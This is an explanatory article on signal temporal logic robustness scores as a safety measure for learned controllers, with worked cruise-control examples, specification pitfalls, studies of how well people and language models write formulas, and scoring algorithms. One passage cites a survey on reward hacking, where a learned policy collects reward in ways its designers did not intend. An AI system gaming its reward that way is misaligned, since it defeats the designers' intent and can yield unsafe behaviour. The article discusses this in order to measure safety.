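# Signal temporal logic robustness scores as a measure of safety for learned control policies

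## Learned controllers, trajectories and robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the distance between two cars or the temperature in a reactor. Each requirement specifies a numerical threshold, such as a distance in metres, and usually a time limit in seconds. The robustness score is a single number calculated from the requirement and a recording of what the system did. A positive score means that the run met the requirement, a negative score means that it did not, and the size of the score shows by how much. Researchers developed the score to test control systems and electronic circuits, and they now also apply it to controllers produced by machine learning, for which no engineer wrote the rule that links measurements to actions.

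### The control loop and the learned policy

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a physical process. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes such systems as combinations of computational and physical components that interact in real time. Examples in *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) include self-driving cars, buildings that adapt their heating to the people inside, and medical devices that adjust therapy to the patient.

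The software and the physical process form a loop. Sensors measure the state of the process, the controller computes an action from the measurements, and actuators carry out the action, which changes the state that the sensors measure next. In adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, a radar measures the gap, the controller computes an acceleration, and the engine or the brakes apply it. The next gap depends on both that acceleration and what the driver in front does, so the car's behaviour can't be predicted from the controller alone.

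Traditionally an engineer designs the rule that turns measurements into actions. In reinforcement learning an algorithm finds it by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The rule is then known as a policy: a function, in current work mostly a neural network, that maps the observed state to an action. After each action the algorithm receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts the policy so as to collect as much reward as possible. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) gives the standard formal version. At each time step t the policy, with parameters θ, picks an action for the current state and earns a reward, written r_t. Training looks for the θ that gives the highest average value of

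$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The average is over all sources of randomness. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

This quantity is a sum, so a long good stretch can outweigh a short bad one. Suppose a cruise-control policy gets 1 point for each second at the driver's chosen speed and loses 10 points for each second with a gap under 5 m. Ignoring the discount, a 200-second drive at the chosen speed with one such second scores 190 points. A policy that stays further back and gets 0.9 points a second scores 180, so the training algorithm will favour the policy that let the gap fall below 5 m. A heavier penalty would fix this case, but someone has to guess the right weight in advance.

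Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) criticize reward functions in their survey of the field, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, because they come without guarantees and can lead to unsafe policies through reward hacking, where a policy collects reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The networks are also hard to interpret and tend to do badly in situations unlike those in training. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis* adds that, even for a fixed requirement, the best control action can change abruptly with the starting state or the position of an obstacle. This makes it hard for a single network to cover all the cases, so one good drive is weak evidence about a drive from a different starting point.

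### From a recorded run to a score

A trajectory is the record of a system's quantities over one run. Many papers call it a trace or a signal. Here is a made-up one, from a car under adaptive cruise control whose radar records the gap to the car ahead once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 |

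The car closes in for four seconds and then drops back. Whether that was acceptable depends on what its designers wanted, and they might have wanted two things:

- Requirement 1: the gap is always at least 5 m.
- Requirement 2: whenever the gap is under 15 m at any time from 0 to 4 s, it is at least 15 m again within 3 s.

Requirement 1 rules out a very short gap. Requirement 2 allows a fairly short gap, which another driver can cause at any time by cutting in, as long as the car restores its distance promptly. The run in the table meets both requirements. Its smallest gap is 9 m. The gap first reads under 15 m at 3 s and is back to 16 m at 6 s, the latest time Requirement 2 allows.

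A specification is a requirement stated exactly, here as an STL formula. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, treat it as the first step towards knowing whether a robot behaves as it should, since without one there is nothing definite to check. The smallest part of a specification is a predicate, a condition on the state that compares a measured or computed quantity with a threshold, such as "the gap is at least 5 m".

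At each moment a predicate has a margin, the signed amount by which it holds or fails. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) defines this as the quantity minus the threshold for an "at least" condition and the threshold minus the quantity for an "at most" condition, so a positive margin always means that the condition holds. At 4 s in the table the gap is 9 m, so the margin of "at least 5 m" is 9 − 5 = 4 m, and the margin of "at least 15 m" is 9 − 15 = −6 m. A car doing 27 m/s under a limit of 30 m/s has a margin of 30 − 27 = 3 m/s.

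The robustness score combines the margins from the whole run into one number, by rules that follow the structure of the formula. For a plain "always" requirement, the score is the smallest margin in the run, which is negative if the limit is exceeded. Yamaguchi and colleagues show two runs of a PID controller, a standard hand-designed type that corrects a system according to its present error, its accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.1. One run peaks at 1.052 and scores +0.048, while the other peaks at 1.298 and scores −0.198. A yes-or-no check would pass the first run and fail the second, but it would not show that the first run peaked less than 5 per cent below the limit.

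Each robustness score is computed for one trajectory and one specification. If the designers of the cruise controller raised the minimum gap from 5 m to 10 m, the run in the table would no longer meet Requirement 1, even though the car's trajectory was the same. Other names for the score include robustness degree, robustness value and spatial robustness.

### Other meanings of robustness

Papers on learned controllers use the word "robustness" in two further senses, sometimes within one paper. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* uses "robust" in its title to describe the controller and "robustness" in its text to mean the quantity that STL assigns to a run.

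Control engineers call a policy robust when it keeps working despite disturbances such as a gust of wind, a slope, a heavier load or a slightly inaccurate sensor. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) measures this with a resilience metric, the largest disturbance under which the system, from a given starting state, still satisfies its specification. In one experiment, on adaptive cruise control with a simple linear controller, the specification required the car to be in one set of states at step 3 and in another at step 4. A calculation from 100 sampled scenarios gave a tolerable disturbance of 0.03. Unlike this metric, which covers a range of disturbances, an STL score describes a single run under the disturbances that happened to occur in it.

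A policy can have either kind of robustness without the other. A policy that follows at exactly 4 m in rain, wind and heavy traffic is robust in the control engineer's sense, but every run scores −1 m on Requirement 1. A policy that scores well above zero on a quiet road may still hit the car ahead the first time that car brakes hard.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows that if disturbances can move a trajectory by no more than some distance from its undisturbed course, and the undisturbed run's score is larger than that distance, then every disturbed run also satisfies the specification. For example, if a run scores 4 m on Requirement 1 and disturbances can change the gap by at most 3 m at any moment, they cannot cause a violation. The 3 m bound has to come from an analysis of the car and the policy together, and that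 analysis is the hard part when the policy is a neural network.

In machine learning, robustness often means a network's resistance to altered inputs. Manganaris and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the known weaknesses of learned policies. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately changed slightly, such as by adjusting a few pixels of a camera image, to make the network's output change a great deal. A tester can look for this vulnerability by comparing the network's outputs on the original and altered inputs, without a trajectory or a specification. The STL score, however, depends on how the changed output affects the trajectory. If an altered radar reading makes the car brake for a tenth of a second when it should have coasted, the gap may hardly change, but if it makes the car accelerate for three seconds, the score may well turn negative.

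### Origins of the logic and the score

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into system design in 1977 with linear temporal logic, which can express that a condition always holds or that an event eventually happens. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), Donzé and Maler noted that this framework ordered events without measuring the time between them, used discrete states, and gave only yes-or-no answers. Later researchers dropped these features one at a time.

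Earlier logics, such as metric temporal logic, let engineers put durations into formulas, for example to require a response within two seconds. In 2004 Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković created STL by adding numerical conditions on real-valued quantities, so that they could check the output of numerical simulators automatically. Their later overview, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describes industrial case studies on a flash memory design and a memory interface. One sample property requires a signal to stay below 6 in absolute value at all times and, whenever a trigger switches on, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Maler and Ničković acknowledge that monitoring is incomplete. It checks only the runs that somebody has produced, so it can catch faults but can't guarantee that the system is correct. The same is true for a learned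 policy, however many of its runs an engineer scores.

The 2004 version of STL determined only whether a signal satisfied a requirement. Fainekos and Pappas proposed a graded measure in 2006 for finite sequences of time-stamped states and extended it to continuous signals in their 2009 paper, working in metric temporal logic. In their motivating example, two signals satisfy the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. One satisfies it only barely, and a little random noise is enough to make it fail. To separate such cases, they defined the robustness degree of a satisfying signal as its distance from the set of all signals that violate the requirement. Any signal that stays closer than this distance to the original at every moment also satisfies the requirement. They also gave a procedure that works through the formula piece by piece and returns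 an estimate that never exceeds the true distance.

Requirements usually concern continuous time, while recordings consist of samples. In their 2009 paper, Fainekos and Pappas also showed that a verdict from samples holds for the continuous signal if the samples are dense enough for the time limits in the formula and the signal cannot change by more than the score between samples. Applying this result to the cruise-control run would require knowing how far the gap could have dipped between the one-second readings.

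Donzé and Maler brought this measure into STL. They argued that a true-or-false verdict suits physical systems poorly, because measurements contain noise and the constants in models and requirements are often estimates. A value just over a limit and a value far over it both count as violations, though a slight change to the system might fix the first. Their definition replaces the true-or-false value of each predicate with its margin and keeps the rest of the logic's structure. Sixteen years later, Tumova and colleagues define the score in essentially the same way.

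The 2010 paper added a second measure, time robustness. Donzé and Maler drew three signals that must be positive at some point within a given interval. One is positive for most of the interval, one has a single short spike, and one turns positive just before the deadline. All three have the same score because they reach the same peak, but a small delay would make the last one fail. Time robustness measures how far events can shift earlier or later before this changes whether the signal meets the requirement. Donzé and Maler also gave an efficient algorithm for computing both measures on signals made of straight-line segments. They showed how to calculate the way the result responds to small changes in a system's parameters, which can help in choosing what to simulate next.

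## Writing the safety requirement as a formula

Donzé and Maler's rules give a score for any STL formula, even one that does not express the intended safety requirement. To write a formula, an engineer chooses measurable quantities, turns conditions on them into predicates, joins the predicates with operators, sets the time bounds, and checks that the recordings are long enough.

### From a sentence to a formula

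A quantity is usable if the recording contains it or an engineer can compute it from the recording. The gap between two cars is usable because the radar measures it, but "a comfortable distance" must first be defined as a number. Simulators provide far more quantities than real sensors do. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that lists the signals available in a robot simulator, with units where the simulator supplies them. For a robot arm that has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer, the paper's requirements use the drawer's position, the contact forces on the arm and the torques commanded at its joints.

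Each condition then becomes a predicate whose threshold is in the same unit as the recorded signal. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) has requirements in feet, knots and minutes, but signals in metres, metres per second and seconds. In the formula, 10,000 feet becomes 3,048, 200 knots becomes 102.89 and 30 minutes becomes 1,800. Copying the 10,000 unchanged would require the aircraft to climb to 10 km.

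The grammar of STL lists every way to build a formula. In the version that Manganaris and colleagues give, with letters for the time operators, it is:

$$\varphi ::= \mu(x) \ge c \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \psi \mid \varphi \vee \psi \mid \varphi \rightarrow \psi \mid G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \mid \varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$$

The sign ::= means "has one of these forms", and the vertical bars separate the forms. The first form is a predicate, μ(x) ≥ c, where μ is a function of the state x, such as the gap, and c is a constant. The other forms contain smaller formulas, φ and ψ, which can have any form on the list.

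| Form | Name | True at time t if |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ | not | φ is false at t |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | and | both are true at t |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | or | at least one is true at t |
| $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ | implies | φ is false at t, or ψ is true at t |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | always | φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | eventually | φ is true at one moment or more from t + a to t + b |
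| $\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ | until | ψ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true from t up to that moment |

Tumova and colleagues define "eventually φ" as "true until φ", and "always φ" as "not eventually not φ", so the list is longer than it needs to be. "Until" is stricter in STL than in English. "Stay under 20 m/s until the radar finds a car" doesn't clearly require the radar to find one, but the STL version is false if the radar doesn't find a car within the time bound.

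The two cruise-control requirements, with the gap in metres and time in seconds, become:

$$R_1 = G_{[0,7]}\,(\text{gap} \ge 5)$$

$$R_2 = G_{[0,4]}\,\big((\text{gap} < 15) \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,(\text{gap} \ge 15)\big)$$

The condition "gap < 15" is shorthand for "not (gap ≥ 15)". In R₂, the inner time bound is measured from each moment the outer operator covers. For example, the gap in the recorded run is 12 m at 3 s, so the formula requires a gap of at least 15 m at some moment from 3 to 6 s. Because that window includes its starting moment, the shorter formula $G_{[0,4]}F_{[0,3]}(\text{gap} \ge 15)$ means the same, but the longer one is easier to compare with the original sentence.

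The writer of a formula must also decide whether a condition has to hold at a single moment or over a period of time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit repeated 47 runs in which a learned robot policy, OpenVLA-OFT, had passed a benchmark's test for putting two mugs on their plates. The test requires both mugs to be in place only for a single moment. In the repeated runs, they let the robot continue for one more second and required the mugs to stay in place throughout that second. Only 16 of the 47 runs met this requirement. In one run that failed, the mug touched the plate while the robot was still holding it, and the robot then lifted it off again.

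The last step is to check the formula's horizon, the length of trajectory needed to evaluate it completely. The horizon is the largest sum of upper time bounds along any chain of nested operators. R₁ has a horizon of 7 s, and R₂ has one of 4 + 3 = 7 s, so the seven-second run is just long enough for both. If R₂ applied up to 7 s instead of 4 s, its horizon would be 10 s. If the gap were then 12 m at 6 s, the run would include only one of the three seconds the car has to recover.

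### Three formulas from a competition

Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list the requirements for a yearly competition between programs that search for violations. The shortest belongs to a model of an F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground:

$$G_{[0,15]}\,(\text{altitude} > 0)$$

Each run lasts 15 s, which is also the horizon, and the runs differ in the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. The formula only rules out hitting the ground. An aircraft that clears the ground by half a metre satisfies the requirement, so a tester who wants a safe clearance has to raise the threshold.

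The second model is a steam condenser, in which a recurrent neural network balances the energy and the mass of cooling water:

$$G_{[30,35]}\,(87 \le \text{pressure} \wedge \text{pressure} \le 87.5)$$

A band has an upper and a lower limit, so the formula needs two predicates joined by "and". Runs last 35 s and the lower time bound is 30 s, so only the last five seconds count, presumably to give the controller time to settle. A pressure of 200 at 10 s would not violate the formula. If such a spike could damage the equipment, a separate requirement has to rule it out.

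In the third model a neural network holds a levitating magnet at a reference position, which changes during the run:

$$G_{[1,37]}\,\big(e > d \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,1]}\,(e < d)\big)$$

Here e is the distance between the actual and the reference position, and d is the tolerance, 0.005 plus 3 per cent of the reference. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. $G_{[0,1]}(e < d)$ means that the magnet stays within the tolerance for one second, and the $F_{[0,2]}$ in front of it means that this one-second period begins within two seconds. The implication applies this requirement only when the magnet is outside the tolerance, and the outer "always" repeats the test at every moment from 1 to 37 s. The horizon is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 s, the length of a run.

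This formula is weaker than the word "settling" suggests. A magnet that repeatedly drifted out of tolerance for 1.5 s and returned for 1.5 s would satisfy it for the whole run, because a full second within tolerance would always begin soon enough. If the designers wanted the magnet to stay within tolerance until the reference next changes, they would need a different formula.

### How a formula goes wrong

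An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a run in which the condition never occurs satisfies the requirement without testing it. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. For example, a drive on an empty road, where the gap stays above 15 m, satisfies R₂ but gives no evidence that the car can restore its distance. One requirement in the competition, for a car with an automatic gearbox, is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 s, the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 s. If the engine reaches 3,000 even once, as late as 29 s into the run, the run satisfies this requirement no matter how fast the car went.

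Recording too slowly can make a condition impossible to meet. Another competition formula, for an engine's fuel controller, restricts a signal from 1 to 5 s after any sudden throttle movement. It defines a sudden rise as the throttle angle going from below 8.8 to above 40 within 0.05 s. The competition's models use a time step of 0.01 s, which is short enough to detect this. In a log with one reading every 0.1 s, each 0.05 s window contains a single reading, which can't be both below 8.8 and above 40. Every run therefore passes unless the program interpolates between readings.

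The same formula has a horizon of 55 s, because it covers throttle movements up to 50 s and the five seconds after each, but Khandait and colleagues allow simulations as short as 51 s. If the throttle moves at 49 s, a 51 s run contains only one of the four seconds that the formula restricts. A program can reject such a run or evaluate the part that exists. Evaluating a partial run makes an "always" easier to satisfy, since there are fewer moments at which it can fail, and an "eventually" harder.

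Engineers can also choose the wrong quantities. Both cruise-control requirements use only the gap ahead. A policy that restores this gap by braking as hard as possible may cause a rear-end collision, and no formula can express that danger if the recording doesn't include the distance to the car behind. The engineer can add a sensor, use a substitute such as a limit on deceleration, or state that the formula omits this hazard.

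A writer may also state a task goal as a safety requirement. "The car reaches the driver's chosen speed within 20 s" is a goal, and a car that misses it in heavy traffic may still be driving safely. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found a large gap between task success and safety in two robot policies that had to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. One policy succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and the other in all 50. The researchers then applied a 140 N limit on contact forces, based on an international specification for robots that work alongside people. Of the 99 successful runs, 89 exceeded the limit, in each case while a finger was pressing the stove button.

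Many of these were brief peaks, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a second requirement, under which the force must stay below 280 N and any force above 140 N must drop back below 140 N within half a second. Only 27 of the 99 runs violated this version. It may well describe better what hurts people, but a change that removes two-thirds of the violations needs to be justified by evidence other than the test results, such as injury data.

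### How well people read formulas

One safeguard is to have a second person read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well this works with 62 adults, most of them without training in formal logic. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. They could answer that a specification was valid, meaning every plan that satisfied it would win the game for the blue team, that it allowed plans that lose, or that no plan could satisfy it.

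Participants were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points, where random guessing among three answers would give about 33 per cent. They did fairly well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous case to misjudge, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text.

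In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each. Some had to construct example trajectories before answering, and for part of that group a program checked that the examples satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, and constructing examples did not significantly improve it. Participants had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Their lead over guessing was about as small as in the earlier study, although the formulas were longer.

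Both tasks were harder than deciding whether one recorded run satisfies a formula, because participants had to consider every run the formula permits. A reviewer of a safety requirement has to do the same. The problem also arises in professional use. *ROVER* (2025) lists ambiguous translation by human regulators among the limitations of its method, in which a regulator writes STL requirements for a robot policy and judges the policy from recorded runs alone.

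### Formulas written by language models

Language models can now draft formulas from English sentences. Ye and colleagues built a test set of engineering requirements in English and Chinese, about three-quarters of which need a calculation such as a unit conversion. They compared general-purpose models from early 2026 with ReasonSTL, a small model they trained for the task and equipped with conversion tools. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas. The first two columns cover English requirements, and the last covers about 200 that people wrote in both languages.

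| Model | Automatic matching | Human judgement | Hand-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 53 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31 | 50 | 51 |

Automatic matching rejects some formulas that differ from the reference only in wording, which explains much of the gap between the first two columns. But human reviewers still judged about half of the formulas wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that their system can draft formulas for an expert to review but can't replace the expert.

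They also sorted 75 errors by another model, GPT-5.4. In 30, the model had added a time operator that the sentence did not require. Given "if the current surges past 75 amperes", for instance, it wrote a condition that is true only at the instant of crossing 75. A run that starts at 80 amperes and stays there never triggers that condition, so it satisfies the formula vacuously. Wrong numbers or units appeared in 26 errors and ambiguous signal names in 26, and some errors fell into more than one category.

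ReasonSTL misplaced a bracket in a requirement for pointing an antenna. For 120 s the pitch had to stay under 1.2 degrees, and whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees it had to fall below 0.5 within 15 s. The model closed the bracket for "always" after the first condition, so the recovery rule applied only at the start of the manoeuvre. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that several models wrote an implication in the wrong direction, a mistake that is similarly easy to miss. The resulting formula looked like an ordinary "if this, then that", but either of two events made the condition false.

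Software can guarantee that a formula is grammatical, but this is weak evidence that the formula has the intended meaning. The figures below are for linear temporal logic, which should be easier to write than signal temporal logic because it has no thresholds or clock times. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the generated formulas were grammatical, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. The system also checked that each formula could be satisfied and was not trivially true. Of the 86.2 per cent that passed every check, at most a third were correct. The best configuration of one small model in *LTLGuard* (2026) did better, with 92.8 per cent grammatical and 67.1 per cent correct. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), Schön, Banse and colleagues build formulas from the answers to multiple-choice questions, which guarantees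 correct grammar, but they still have to measure accuracy separately.

Much of the difficulty lies in connecting words to the system. In tests for *GinSign* (2025), an earlier translator called Lang2LTL got the operators right in every warehouse instruction, but its accuracy dropped to 38.8 per cent when each condition also had to refer to the right element of the warehouse.

### Checks before scoring

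Since neither reading nor grammar checks catch these errors reliably, the writer should run the formula on trajectories with known verdicts. At least one must pass and one must fail, and the writer should decide which is which from the original sentence before computing anything. For R₂ the recorded run can serve as the first, and a small change to it gives the second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
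|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, must pass (m) | 30 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Gap, must fail (m) | 30 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the second run the gap falls below 15 m at 3 s and is still only 13 m at 6 s. If the writer has made the antenna mistake and left the recovery rule outside the "always", the program tests the rule only at 0 s, when the gap is 30 m, and wrongly passes the run. A run that started at 10 m and stayed there would not expose the mistake, because the rule is already violated at 0 s and the program would correctly fail the run. The violation in a test trajectory should therefore come late.

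If a trajectory meets the requirement but fails the formula, the formula is too strict. Ye and colleagues found such a formula among their own reference answers. The requirement allowed a robot's hand to be up to 5 cm from its target, but the formula allowed only 5 mm in each direction. Testing the formula on a made-up trajectory with the hand 3 cm from the target would have revealed the error.

Two trajectories can't prove a formula correct, and the participants in the study by Hurley and colleagues still made many mistakes after constructing examples. It helps to add a run for each operator and each time bound, such as a recovery that comes just in time and another that comes just too late. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tool also checks before a run that every signal name in the formula exists in the simulator. This catches misspellings, but the thresholds in its specification files have no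 units attached, so someone still has to check that they match the units of the signals.

Before any scoring, one can also count how often the condition of each implication occurs in the real recordings. If the gap drops below 15 m between 0 and 4 s in only 3 of 500 drives, the other 497 pass R₂ vacuously, and only those three provide evidence about recovery.

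## Computing the score from a recorded trajectory

Once a formula has passed its checks, a program can compute the robustness score from the formula and the recording, without access to the policy or a model of the car. The calculation uses only subtractions, changes of sign, minima and maxima, so a person can score a short run by hand. Most difficulties arise because the recording doesn't show what happened between readings or, if the run stopped early, what would have happened in the remainder.

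### The rules

Each part φ of a formula has its own score at each time t, written ρ(φ, t). The score of the run is the score of the whole formula at time 0. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives the standard rules:

| Form | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| $\mu(x) \ge c$ | the margin, μ(x) − c at time t |
| $\neg\varphi$ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
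| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ | the larger of −ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the smallest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | the largest score of φ from t + a to t + b |

An "and" fails if either part fails, so its score is the lower of the two parts' scores. Similarly, the score for "always" is the lowest score at any moment within its time bound. "Or" and "eventually" require only one success, so they take the highest score available. The standard score uses the exact minimum and maximum, but some researchers replace them with averages or smooth approximations.

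"Until" combines both operations:

$$\rho(\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\;t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\; \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)$$

To score "φ until ψ" at time t, the program considers each time t′ at which the wait for ψ could end. It compares the score of ψ at t′ with the lowest score of φ from t to t′ and keeps the smaller. The result is the largest of the values kept.

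For example, take the recorded cruise-control run from 3 s onwards, and require the gap to stay at or above 10 m until it is at least 15 m, within 3 s:

| Possible end t′ (s) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Margin of "at least 15 m" | −3 | −6 | −4 | 1 |
| Lowest margin of "at least 10 m" so far | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Smaller of the two | −3 | −6 | −4 | −1 |

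The largest number in the bottom row is −1, so the run violates the requirement. The gap returns to 16 m, but it first falls to 9 m.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether φ must still hold at t′. The formula above requires it, but Yamaguchi and colleagues' monitoring library, RTAMT, requires φ only before t′. The difference matters when φ and ψ exclude each other, as in "the gap is under 15 m until it is at least 15 m". From 3 s in the same run, this formula scores +1 under RTAMT's definition and −1 under the one above. Tumova and colleagues use RTAMT's definition for the true-or-false verdict and the one above for the score, so here the formula would be true but have a negative score.

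### Scoring the cruise-control run

The table below applies the rules to the whole run. Each value in the last row is the largest margin in the row above, taken over the same column and the next three.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 30 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Margin of "at least 5 m" | 25 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
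| Margin of "at least 15 m" | 15 | 9 | 2 | −3 | −6 | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| "At least 15 m within 3 s" | 15 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | | | |

Requirement 1, that the gap is always at least 5 m, takes the smallest margin in its row and scores +4 m.

In Requirement 2 the implication does not affect the score, because each 3 s window includes its starting moment. The outer "always" therefore takes the smallest value in the last row, and Requirement 2 scores +1 m. The score comes from the 16 m reading at 6 s, which is the last reading in the window that starts at 3 s, when the gap was too short.

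Joining the two requirements with "and" gives a single score, the smaller of 4 and 1, which is again +1 m.

Shortening the recovery deadline from 3 s to 2 s narrows each window to three readings. The last row becomes 15, 9, 2, −3 and 1, and the score falls to −3 m because the window that starts at 3 s now contains only gaps of 12, 9 and 11 m, the largest of which is 3 m too short.

### Sliding windows

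Searching the whole window for each starting moment is fine for eight readings but slow for long recordings. For example, one requirement in the ARCH-COMP competition involves five cars in a line. For every moment from 0 to 70 s, the last two cars must be at least 15 units apart at some point in the next 30 s. With a reading every 0.01 s, a single run has about 7,000 starting moments with 3,000 readings in each window, which requires about 21 million comparisons.

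Donzé and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing the scores of each part of the formula for all moments at once. Their program starts with the predicates and moves up through the formula, using the scores of each part as input to the part above it. For "eventually", the program finds the largest value in a moving window with Daniel Lemire's method, which keeps a short queue of candidates. A value stays in the queue only while no later value in the window is as large, so the maximum is always at the front.

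When the window moves forward, the program removes the front value if it has dropped out of the window. It then removes values from the back of the queue until it meets one larger than the new reading, and adds the new reading at the end. Applied to the margins of "at least 15 m", with a window of four readings, this gives:

| Window (s) | Drops out at the front | New reading | Removed from the back | Queue afterwards | Maximum |
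|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | | | | 15, 9, 2, −3 | 15 |
| 1–4 | 15 | −6 | none | 9, 2, −3, −6 | 9 |
| 2–5 | 9 | −4 | −6 | 2, −3, −4 | 2 |
| 3–6 | 2 | 1 | −4, −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–7 | none | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The program can discard −6 when −4 arrives, because −4 is larger and will stay in the window longer. Each reading enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the method needs at most two comparisons per reading, however long the window is. For the five cars, the method makes about 20,000 comparisons instead of 21 million. "Always" uses the same procedure with the signs flipped.

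"Until" needs an extra step. Donzé and colleagues prove that φ U ψ with time bounds a and b has the same score as a combination of simpler formulas:

$$F_{[a,b]}\,\psi \;\wedge\; G_{[0,a]}\,(\varphi\,U\,\psi)$$

The "until" on the right has no time limit, and a program can compute it in one pass from the end of the recording to the beginning. For sampled data, Alcan (2026), in *ScanSTL*, writes each step of this pass as

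$$h_t = \max\big(\min(p_t, q_t),\; \min(p_t, h_{t+1})\big)$$

where p and q are the scores of φ and ψ, and h is the score of the "until". The two terms cover the two ways to succeed at time t: either the waiting ends now, or φ holds now and the rest succeeds from the next reading on.

The computing time is proportional to the length of the recording, but it can grow steeply with the depth of the formula. Donzé and colleagues treat the signal as straight lines between readings. Where two lines cross between readings, the program stores the crossing as an extra point, which the next operator must also process. In the worst case, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of nested operators. In a test with random formulas 20 levels deep, some results had over 10,000 times as many points as the original signal, though the average growth was only about 12 per cent per level. The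 researchers doubted that people would write such deeply nested formulas, since they are hard to understand. Requirement 2 has only three levels. A program that uses only the readings avoids the problem, because no operator can add points.

In timings published in 2013, a new method evaluated an "eventually" over 100,000 readings in about 0.02 s, and an older program, DP-TaLiRo, took 17 to 27 s depending on the window. An "until" took 0.2 s with the new method and about 490 s with DP-TaLiRo. For over a decade, therefore, scoring a few hundred recorded drives has taken little time compared with producing them.

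### Between the readings

Suppose a motorcycle cut through in front of the car between the readings at 4 and 5 s, and was 4 m ahead at 4.5 s. The true score of Requirement 1 is then 4 − 5 = −1 m, but the score computed from the readings is still +4 m. No program can correct this error, because the recording contains no sign of the motorcycle.

Missing moments can only make the computed score for a plain "always" too high, since the true minimum may lie between two readings. They can only make the score for a plain "eventually" too low, because the reading they leave out may be the maximum. Requirement 2 nests one of these operators inside the other, so its score can be too high or too low.

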